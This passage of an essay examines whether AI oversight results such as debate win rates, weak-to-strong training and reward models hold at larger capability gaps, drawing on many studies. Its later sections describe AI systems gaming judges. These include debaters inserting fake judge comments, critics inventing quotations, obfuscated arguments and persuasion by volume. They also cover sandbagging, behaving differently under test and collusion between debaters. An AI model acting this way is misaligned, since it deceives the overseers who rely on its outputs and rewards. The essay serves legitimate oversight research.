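Cross-validation, a common check, leaves out some of the data, fits the curve to the rest and measures how well the curve predicts the omitted points. If those points are chosen at random, most of them have neighbours on both sides, so the check mainly tests how well the curve interpolates rather than how well it extrapolates.

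A good fit to measured data does little to settle which projection is right, as a dispute about AI progress shows. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has software engineers and AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a professional. METR fitted an exponential curve to time horizons by release date. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the same figures for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, and the exponential's was 340. This comparison favours the S-curve because they fitted it to minimise this error, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Still, the fit alone gave no reason to reject the S-curve.

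The two curves give very different projections. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, and Ge and colleagues' fit put that point at 6 June 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months later, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives it a horizon of 214 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly seven hours at most. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. METR had revised its task suite in the meantime, but that probably doesn't explain so large a difference.

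Ge and colleagues used the S-curve to show that existing forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, not as a forecast of their own. They wrote that data alone cannot rule out either continued growth or a plateau. They also built a second model in which the gains from ordinary training and from training for reasoning follow separate S-curves. In that model, the inflection point for reasoning falls in June 2026, so the figures for Opus 4.6 don't count against it in the same way.

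*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares two curves for how AI success on mathematical programming puzzles falls with the time people need to solve them, METR's logistic curve and an exponential decay. The two curves rank AI models very similarly and give time horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper calls the logistic curve a convenient functional form and notes that METR's method has no underlying model of how a system solves a problem. Without such a model, there is no reason to trust either curve on puzzles much harder than those in the set.

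### Whether the same mechanism is at work

A better reason to extend a curve is that whatever produced the measured results will also operate beyond the measured range. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel examines this kind of argument in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. The argument faces a problem he calls the *extrapolator's circle*. The result of testing a substance on rats applies to people only if people resemble rats in the respects that matter. But to find out whether they do, researchers seem to need to know how the substance affects people, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the rat study.

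In oversight, results from debates between today's models apply to much stronger debaters only if those debaters affect the judge in the same way. The direct test is to run debates with the stronger models on questions with known answers and count the judge's mistakes. A team that could run this test on the questions it cared about would not need a projection.

Steel replies that researchers can compare the two cases at a few points without knowing the outcome in the second. They first work out how the cause produces its effect in the animal, step by step. Then they check the target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that readily causes liver cancer in rats but much less readily in mice. Researchers can't ethically feed it to people to see which animal they resemble, but they can study how the human liver processes it,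 particularly at the step where mice make it harmless. At that step, people are more like rats.

For debate, the steps might be that the critic finds the flaw and describes it in a form the judge can check, then the judge checks it and changes the verdict. A team can examine some of these steps without knowing the right answers. For example, it could measure how often the judge does its own checking, as Elasky and colleagues did, before relying on a new pair of models. But testing whether the critic finds real flaws in very hard work requires ground truth, so Steel's method only partly breaks the circle.

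The method also requires a target that already exists. Researchers choosing between the rat and the mouse could study human livers, but nobody can check any step of the process in a model two generations away. The method is useful for the next model between training and deployment, which is also when a nested chain with approximate continuity would test its next step. The method gives much less support to a figure for the end of the chain.

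Even where the same mechanism operates beyond the measured range, it may justify only part of the projection. If a judge benefits because the critic finds flaws, we can reasonably expect some benefit from a better critic. To project a win rate of 79%, we also need to know how often the critic succeeds and how often the judge follows the critic.

Sometimes the mechanism gives a reason not to extend a line. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini gets up to five attempts to write a backdoor that works and passes the program's original tests, and then has to get it past a majority of five verdicts from the Guard. Stronger Houdinis did better only at the first stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working backdoor always has a 50% chance of escaping detection:

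| Houdini's general Elo | Produces a working backdoor | Escapes detection if it works | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| 1200 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 1300 | 90% | 50% | 45% |

Converted to Elo ratings, these results lie close to a straight line, and extending it to 1400 predicts that the Houdini will win 65% of the time. But if only the first stage is improving, the Houdini can never win more than 50%. Someone who knew about the two stages would therefore cap the projection at 50%. They would also know that a rise in the rate at which working backdoors escape detection could prove them wrong.

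Engineers who test how long products last have a strict version of this rule. In accelerated life testing, they run a device at high temperature, voltage or load so that it fails within weeks, then use a formula to estimate its life in normal use. For faults that heat speeds up, a common choice is the Arrhenius relationship, in which the lifetime at absolute temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy needed to start the damaging reaction and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The formula works only if the device fails in the same way at the test temperature and the normal one. *Pitfalls of Accelerated Testing* (Meeker and Escobar, 1998) describes what happens when the type of failure changes.

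One pitfall is that the test can conceal a failure mode. Suppose a device has two possible faults, one with an *E* of 1.0 electronvolts and the other with an *E* of 0.3, so heat speeds up the first much more than the second. The lifetimes at 150 °C are invented, and the rest are calculated from the formula.

| Temperature | Typical time to the first fault | Typical time to the second fault |
|---|---|---|
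| 150 °C (test) | 500 hours | 10,000 hours |
| 130 °C (test) | 1,950 hours | 15,000 hours |
| 40 °C (normal use) | 7.6 million hours | 180,000 hours |

Nearly every device in the test fails from the first fault. The engineers fit the formula very closely to those failures and project a life of about 870 years, but in normal use devices fail from the second fault after about 20 years. Testing more devices at the same temperatures would have made the projection more precise but no more accurate.

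Choosing a weak overseer to widen the capability gap makes failures common enough to study, but it may also change the kind of failure. The gpt-oss-20B judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiment approved faulty code after listing checks that didn't match what the code did. An expert reviewing a superhuman programmer's work might check everything diligently and still be unable to follow the code. An Elo fit would record a rating deficit for both overseers, but more careful checking would help only the first.

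So a win rate is a safer basis for projection when researchers also record why the overseer lost. If weak judges mostly fail by not checking and stronger judges mostly fail by not understanding, a single curve fitted to both combines two different processes. A stable mix of reasons across the measured range is some evidence that a single process causes the losses. It can't rule out a failure like the second fault in the table, which was present at every temperature but rarely had time to appear.

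### Proofs that cover every gap

A theorem could make the size of the gap irrelevant. When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they argued by analogy with computational complexity theory that if both debaters play optimally, a judge who can check only short arguments can get correct answers to problems believed to be far too hard for the judge to solve alone. The argument places no limit on how capable the debaters may be, but applying it to real systems would require several assumptions. One debater would have to be able to find and explain the winning case for the truth with a realistic amount of effort, the other would have to oppose it and not collude, and training would have to produce such debaters. The disputed question would also have to break down into steps small enough for the judge, who would have to get those steps right even when a very persuasive system chooses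 which ones to present. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, relaxes the first of these assumptions with protocols in which an honest debater can win with limited computation against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. The judge must still be reliable, and whether a person's error rate on small steps stays low as debaters get stronger is an empirical question about a gap that nobody has tested. A proof therefore replaces one projection with several, though some of these may be easier to test.

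### How earlier projections turned out

Someone who can't explain why a trend should continue may still point out that similar trends have continued. How much this helps depends on how many past projections there are and how closely they resemble the new one. Suppose each projection has the same unknown chance of failing, and the first five all succeed. The chance of failure could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, because at that failure rate five successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 successes in a row. Few projections of oversight performance have been checked, so people rely on track records from neighbouring fields.

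The best-known example is pretraining. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, fell along a power law as model size, training data or computation increased. Their largest model had about 1.5 billion parameters. Later that year OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion, and its loss stayed close to a power law. The extrapolation had succeeded at more than 100 times the size of the largest model used in the original fit.

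Kaplan and colleagues also used these fits to recommend how to spend a larger computing budget, and the recommendation was wrong. They estimated that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of the budget, so with 100 times more computation, the model should be 29 times larger and trained on only about 3.5 times more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by a factor of 10 each in this case. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on about the same computing budget. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast a model's parameters change during training. Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the schedule to the length of each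 run.

In this case the fitted exponent was already wrong at small scale, rather than the trend breaking at a large one. The error made little practical difference until developers multiplied their budgets, when it became expensive. A slightly wrong oversight slope could likewise matter little at small capability gaps and much more at large ones. Researchers found the scaling mistake because measuring loss costs little and needs no expert, since the text itself contains the correct next word. Oversight at a large gap may have no such answer to check against.

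METR's time horizons are a closer precedent, because they concern what AI systems can do and have been projected into a range that nobody has measured. METR's original March 2025 report found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and projected that within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. METR gives a 60-minute horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Doubling every seven months would bring that to a little over three hours after a year, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 at about that time was 12 hours.

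The original projection was right that horizons would keep growing, but its rate was too slow. The 89-day doubling time fits recent models better, but METR calculated it from data that already included many of them, so it doesn't yet count as a successful forecast. The choice of rate matters a great deal, because growing from a one-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. That is a little over four years at the slower rate and under two at the faster.

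A doubling may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth but stress that it is entirely empirical, since release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons. Arena ratings could have similar flat stretches, where a model gains 100 points without becoming much harder to oversee.

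Nguyen and Fithian note that the series of updates ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR put that model's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks can't support reliable measurements above that length. METR could in principle raise this limit by writing longer tasks and paying people to attempt them. Even within the measured range, METR used expert estimates instead of measured human times for 29% of the tasks, because it had too few valid attempts or none. Human times for tasks longer than 16 hours will be slower and more expensive to collect, so a fast trend can get ahead of the measurements needed to check it.

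The third precedent concerns oversight itself. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, that searched for better weak-to-strong training methods. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. In five days (800 hours of agent time in total), the agents recovered 0.97 on a dataset of people's preferences between chat answers.

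Part of that figure probably reflects selection. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to the scoring system, so the test data also determined which method won, and some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding one. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

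Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method combined the weak teacher's labels with the strong model's own preferences between answers, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that better questioning would have brought out stronger preferences, and they tried only one simple format. The result can't be plotted on the same curve as the 0.97, partly because it isn't a share of a gap. The method also wasn't the highest-scoring one. The full report gives it 0.78 on the small models, although the summary describes the method tried on Sonnet 4 as the most effective.

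The study tested one method in one way, so it is weak evidence that weak-to-strong methods fail at scale. It is better evidence about how such failures happen. A score on small models doesn't show which feature of those models the method depends on, and here that feature was too weak to use in the larger model. Knowing the mechanism let the researchers explain the failure afterwards. They could have looked for the feature in Sonnet 4 beforehand, without training anything, which is the kind of check Steel recommends.

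A later study with the same kind of agents, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had more success. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and developed them on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues then applied the best methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement carried over for all ten behaviours.

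The April study and the later one aren't directly comparable, because the later one involved no weak supervisor and its agents optimised their methods against public benchmarks that can score a model of any size. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues found that optimising against only one didn't produce a method that generalised. They also required the held-out benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the others, because a fix for one cause of deception, such as pressure, may not work on another, such as an instruction to lie. The methods therefore transferred under conditions chosen to make transfer likely. This is sound practice, but it provides little evidence about failures that nobody has characterised.

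The size ratio is also modest. Going from a 2-billion-parameter model to one 4.7 times larger is a much shorter extrapolation than going from the 4-billion-parameter student to a production model. Chen and colleagues also chose which methods to test at scale partly by their scores on the held-out benchmarks, so the gains on those benchmarks may be somewhat inflated. The stronger evidence is an automated audit, Petri, in which one model holds a conversation designed to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the result. Nobody used the audit to select these methods, and they still reduced almost every bad behaviour on the larger models.

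One experiment in the same study comes closer to a step of nested oversight. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and that version of Opus scores 158. Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the distance to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. So a slightly weaker model can do useful alignment work on a slightly stronger one, at least for ten known problems.

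The gap was only two points, though, and the score came from the audit. In the study's main experiments, another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, conducted and judged the audits. If a much stronger model learned to behave well only in conversations that looked like audits, its score would rise in the same way. Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that made the larger models more aware of being tested, which reduces this risk for current models. They didn't test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model in development would normally go through.

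## How a measured trend could stop holding

A system's behavior can change after researchers measure it, for example through further training. If the change is large enough, a curve fitted to the old results no longer predicts much about the system in use.

### Telling a regime change from noise and decline

A *regime change* is a change in what produces the results, so that the fitted curve no longer describes them. Suppose researchers measure an overseer's win rate at many capability gaps and fit a curve *f*. If the process changes at some point *c*, the results follow two different curves:

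win rate at gap *g* = *f*(*g*) + *e* below *c*

win rate at gap *g* = *h*(*g*) + *e* above *c*

Here *e* is chance error, and *h* is a new curve that measurements below *c* do not determine. The change can be gradual, and it can also happen along other axes, such as argument length or the number of training steps.

Noise is the *e* in these formulas, and it shrinks as researchers play more games at the same gap. Steady decline is part of *f*. If a fit predicts that the win rate will fall from 70% to 64% and it does, oversight is getting worse but the trend holds. After a regime change, the fit no longer matches the results, and more games at the same gap only make the mismatch clearer.

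A badly chosen curve can cause the same mismatch even when nothing has changed. The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for model size was already wrong at small scale, and better-tuned small runs could have corrected it. However, even careful measurements below *c* would not reveal *h*.

A regime change can alter a curve's level, its slope or its whole shape. In an invented game, the Guard's lead in domain Elo is 300 minus half the capability gap, and the regime changes at a gap of 250.

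| Gap | Fitted trend | Level: lead drops by 200 points | Slope: lead falls three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 300 | 70% | 43% | 64% |
| 400 | 64% | 36% | 43% |
| 600 | 50% | 24% | 12% |

The change in level is obvious at the first gap beyond 250. By 600, the change in slope lowers the win rate more than the change in level does, but at 300 it lowers it by only 6 points, about the chance variation in a win rate measured over 50 games. In a change of shape, a rising curve starts to fall or a falling curve starts to rise. The best-documented cases come from reinforcement learning against a judge.

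### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate depends on the critic finding the flaw in a wrong answer. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this can fail even when both debaters know that the answer is wrong. When people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. It has many steps, nearly all of them true. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument.

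Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The honest debater proves that the number has factors without finding any. The dishonest one picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to defeat a real debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. In the physics debates, they found no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater, which is probably unrealistic.

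To see how this could affect a fitted curve, suppose every false argument contains one flawed step, the critic can examine 100 steps, and the judge accepts any argument in which the critic finds no flaw.

| Steps in the argument | False arguments that the critic exposes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% |

Researchers who tested arguments of up to 100 steps would fit a flat line at 100%, and actual performance would fall sharply just past their longest test. Stronger critics examine more steps, so the drop would come at longer arguments. But stronger systems also take on longer tasks, so whether oversight ever reaches the drop depends on which grows faster, the number of steps critics can examine or the length of the tasks.

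The best-developed reply is the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, breaks her answer into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, assigns each subclaim a probability and does not have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins. In the RSA example, Bob could give both of the dishonest debater's claims a low probability, and she would have no reliable way to show that either figure was wrong.

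Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob wins on average against false arguments, using computing effort comparable to Alice's. An honest Alice also wins, but only if she can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps that must all hold. If Bob lowers his probability for each step from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls to 37%, so he would defeat the argument even though every step is true.

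With long arguments, the new protocol therefore leads the judge to reject some true answers, whereas the original rules could lead it to accept false ones. Rejecting true answers makes the protocol less useful but is safer when verdicts serve as training rewards. A team that plotted only overall accuracy might see similar falls under either set of rules.

The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error. The proof constructs its efficient Bob by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, which works only once Alice's strategy is fixed. Both players keep changing during training, so experiments would have to show whether training produces such a Bob.

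### Persuasion that outruns checking

A judge can also lose track of the truth without any hidden flaw, if arguments arrive faster than anyone can check them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a text conversation moves people's opinions on ten British policy questions, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

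| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average. An overseer who had practised only against people, even skilled ones, would never have met persuasion this strong.

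The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, so 37 claims is roughly one every 23 seconds. Across the tested conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

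The limited and unlimited versions were the same models with the same general Elo, but their effects on opinion differed by more than 4 points. Any curve plotted against general ability would miss this difference. If a team tests an overseer with short messages and then allows long ones in deployment, the overseer's accuracy could drop even though the models have not changed.

The experiments didn't test oversight, however. Participants gave opinions on questions with no correct answer, and nobody argued the other side. That makes the set-up closest to consultancy, where earlier studies also found judges easy to mislead. Judges might be harder to mislead if an opponent pointed out false claims or if they had time to look things up.

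The most direct remedy is to limit how much the overseen system can write. This worked in the study, but it also prevents the system from explaining anything that needs more space. The AI's persuasive effect faded with time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again five to ten months later. The fading is reassuring about elections but less so about oversight, where a verdict can be used to approve code or train a model within seconds.

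### Training against the judge

In the experiments so far, the judge tested the overseen system only once. When developers use the judge's verdicts as rewards, the system adapts to the judge, including its mistakes. *Over-optimisation* begins when this adaptation starts to do harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime in which raising the measured reward strictly lowers the true reward.

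Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard early measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used scores from a model with 6 billion parameters instead and called these the *gold* reward. They trained smaller *proxy* models to imitate the gold model, then optimised a language model against a proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

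One of their two methods, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For this they fitted

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *R* is the gold reward, and *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of a standard distance between probability distributions, the KL divergence.) The reward peaks at *d* = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at 2.5. A straight line through the points at *d* = 0.5 and *d* = 1 would predict a reward of 2.9 at *d* = 4, where the formula gives 0.8.

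Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers to choose from, then tested it with 60,000, and it held. The larger *n* raised *d* by only about 30%, because *d* grows very slowly with *n*. Still, they predicted results they hadn't yet seen, which few oversight studies have done. It also means that a fall after a rise isn't always a regime change. A line fitted to the early gains would miss the fall, but a formula that includes both the rise and the fall can predict it.

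A developer would see only the proxy score, because the gold score stands for the true quality, which nobody can look up. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a good formula for the proxy score, and their extrapolations consistently underestimated it. A developer watching that score during training would have seen better results than expected while the true quality was getting worse.

The results also suggest how developers could manage the problem. Larger proxy models raised the gold score smoothly and predictably. More training data also raised it, but less regularly, and below about 2,000 comparisons it made very little difference. A language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. However, the gold judge was a model, and its labels lacked the haste and bias of human labels.

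In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn high scores from a proxy of human approval. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on reading questions and programming problems, without instructing them to mislead anyone. Real people then judged the outputs, with three minutes per question and ten per program. After training, people approved the outputs more often, but the outputs were barely more correct.

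| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | People's error rate before | People's error rate after | Equivalent loss in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on human verdicts about such answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 109 |
| Reading, reward based on Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 52 |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 107 |

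The last column uses the Elo formula to convert the accuracy figures to rating points. The models before and after training would sit at nearly the same point on a curve over general ability, but the people overseeing them lost the equivalent of 50 to 110 rating points, which is a change in level. In the first row, people also scored below 50% on a question with two possible answers, which a fitted curve with a floor at 50% would have ruled out.

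The time limits made the judges' job harder than it would be for a careful expert, and the models are now old. With more time or tools for checking, people might have resisted better. But developers who collect feedback at scale also have to hurry their judges, so the time limits were realistic.

### What happens when the debaters are trained

Debate is supposed to prevent this kind of failure, because an opponent is rewarded for exposing whatever the judge would miss. Until recently, most of the evidence came from models that had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models to debate and tracked the judge's reliability throughout training.

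The overseen system was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. The task was competition-style mathematics with known answers. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The overseen system started slightly below that and soon overtook it. In the baseline, the system (Alice) wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate, a second copy (Bob) wrote a short critique before the vote and received one minus Alice's reward. The answer key was used only to measure the results.

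Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (*TP*·*TN* − *FP*·*FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* counts the correct solutions that the judge approves, and *TN* the incorrect ones it rejects. *FP* counts the incorrect solutions it approves, and *FN* the correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves all of them along with 24 of the 30 incorrect ones. Its accuracy is 76%, but its MCC is only 0.39.

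In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily and the solutions became less accurate. Alice learned to add comments that appeared to come from the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did so in about 90% of cases. The judge's own written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice did not develop these tricks, although she still skipped steps.

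| What Alice trained on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's votes on her solution | 72.6% |
| The judge's votes after a critique | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the answer key. The gain is only two points. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but note that this is overconfident because the calculation assumes repeated attempts at the same problem are independent. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

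Part of that stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players balanced, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Debate's higher peak shows that it wasn't just an undertrained baseline. But the judge might still have become unreliable under debate if the run had been longer. Games between versions of the players from different points in training suggest that both had mostly stopped improving by about 40% of the way through, which makes a late collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

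The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. This judge was most reliable with both a critique and a rebuttal from Alice, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with neither. The solutions' accuracy followed the same order. The rebuttal slowed the decline in the weakened judge's MCC to about the rate seen for the standard judge with a critique alone. Its MCC still started lower, but the final accuracy was nearly as good. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal gave the standard judge no advantage.

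The transcripts are less encouraging than the scores. When the judge was weakened, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice's rebuttals used emphatic and accusatory language. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than when it saw only the critique.

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every game. Kenton and colleagues then capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless the players are restricted. But the cap also prevents Bob from properly explaining subtle errors. In a similar 2026 study, Wells and colleagues found that solutions improved but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton's team points out that the model in that study had almost mastered its task before training began, and thinks this led Wells and colleagues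 to limit its reasoning artificially.

Such failures may also spread quickly. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when a judge set the rewards than when they came from an answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a trick that works on a few prompts could soon work on most of them, and a curve fitted before the model found the trick would be wrong throughout.

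Paul Christiano, who co-invented RLHF and debate, is more pessimistic about such remedies. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, he argued that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating, and he called the available fixes "promising but partial". Kenton's results fit that description reasonably well.

### Systems that hold back or notice the test

An experiment can also go wrong if the overseen system *sandbags*, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability. Researchers would then place it too far to the left on the capability axis. Suppose a Houdini line has a slope of 0.6 and a model hides 200 points of general Elo. The fitted line would then put the model's Houdini Elo 120 points too low. A Guard projected to lead by 100 points and win 64% of games would actually trail by 20 points and win 47%.

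Ryd and colleagues, from the MATS programme, Redwood Research, Oxford and Anthropic, tested whether training can bring out an ability that a model hides. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, one team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers when instructed to, in up to 90% of cases. A second team tried to undo this using a weaker supervisor, either GPT-4o-mini or the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The team could train the model to imitate the supervisor's answers, use reinforcement learning with the supervisor as judge, or do both.

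| Training method | Share of real performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini | 85% to 94% |
| Imitating Llama 3.1-8B, on mathematics | 40% |
| Imitating ten verified answers | 83% to 99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost none on mathematics |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88% to 99%, even with Llama 3.1-8B |
| The same with Llama 3.1-8B, when the model can tell training from deployment | 36% on mathematics, 60% on science |

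With imitation alone, recovery fell sharply as the supervisor got weaker, but adding reinforcement learning removed most of that decline. Imitation made the model attempt correct answers again, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward. The decline was therefore more a limit of imitation alone than a fixed limit on weak supervision. A projection based only on the imitation results would have predicted that recovery collapses with weaker supervisors.

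The last row is the most serious because a model that can tell whether it is in training can cooperate there and hold back again once it is in use. Under the same supervisor, recovery on mathematics had been 88% when the model couldn't tell the difference. Ryd and colleagues conclude that developers must make training and deployment indistinguishable to the model. This may get harder. According to The Decoder, Anthropic already reports in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 that models are getting better at recognising test scenarios and adjusting their behaviour.

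A curve fitted to test results can predict further tests accurately and still be wrong about deployment if models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. If stronger models recognise tests more often, the difference between test and deployment results grows with capability, and it may make oversight appear to improve.

### Debaters on the same side

The guarantees for debate assume that the debaters are opponents. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse a zero-sum game, so within a single debate neither player has any reason to help the other. But two copies of the same model might share an aim that matters more to them than the score, such as getting a particular piece of code approved.

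If the advocate and critic cooperated, the judge would be in a consultancy without knowing it. In Khan and colleagues' story experiment, model judges were much less accurate in consultancy than in debate, and more persuasive advocates helped them only in debate. Cooperation could therefore both lower the judge's accuracy and make it fall as advocates become more persuasive. The judge might do even worse than in an ordinary consultancy, because it would take the critic's silence as evidence that the answer was sound.

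In the closest experiment on this, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to lead a weakened judge to the wrong verdict. Both complied at first, but during training Alice stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, since that was the easier way to win. Her peak accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary debate, but the judge did worse because Bob kept inventing errors.

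This is encouraging about the rewards, but it is weak evidence about collusion that would persist despite them. Alice and Bob were still rewarded for opposing each other, and they had no goal of their own to coordinate on. Developers could also use different models as the two debaters, but I know of no evidence on how much that would reduce the risk of collusion.

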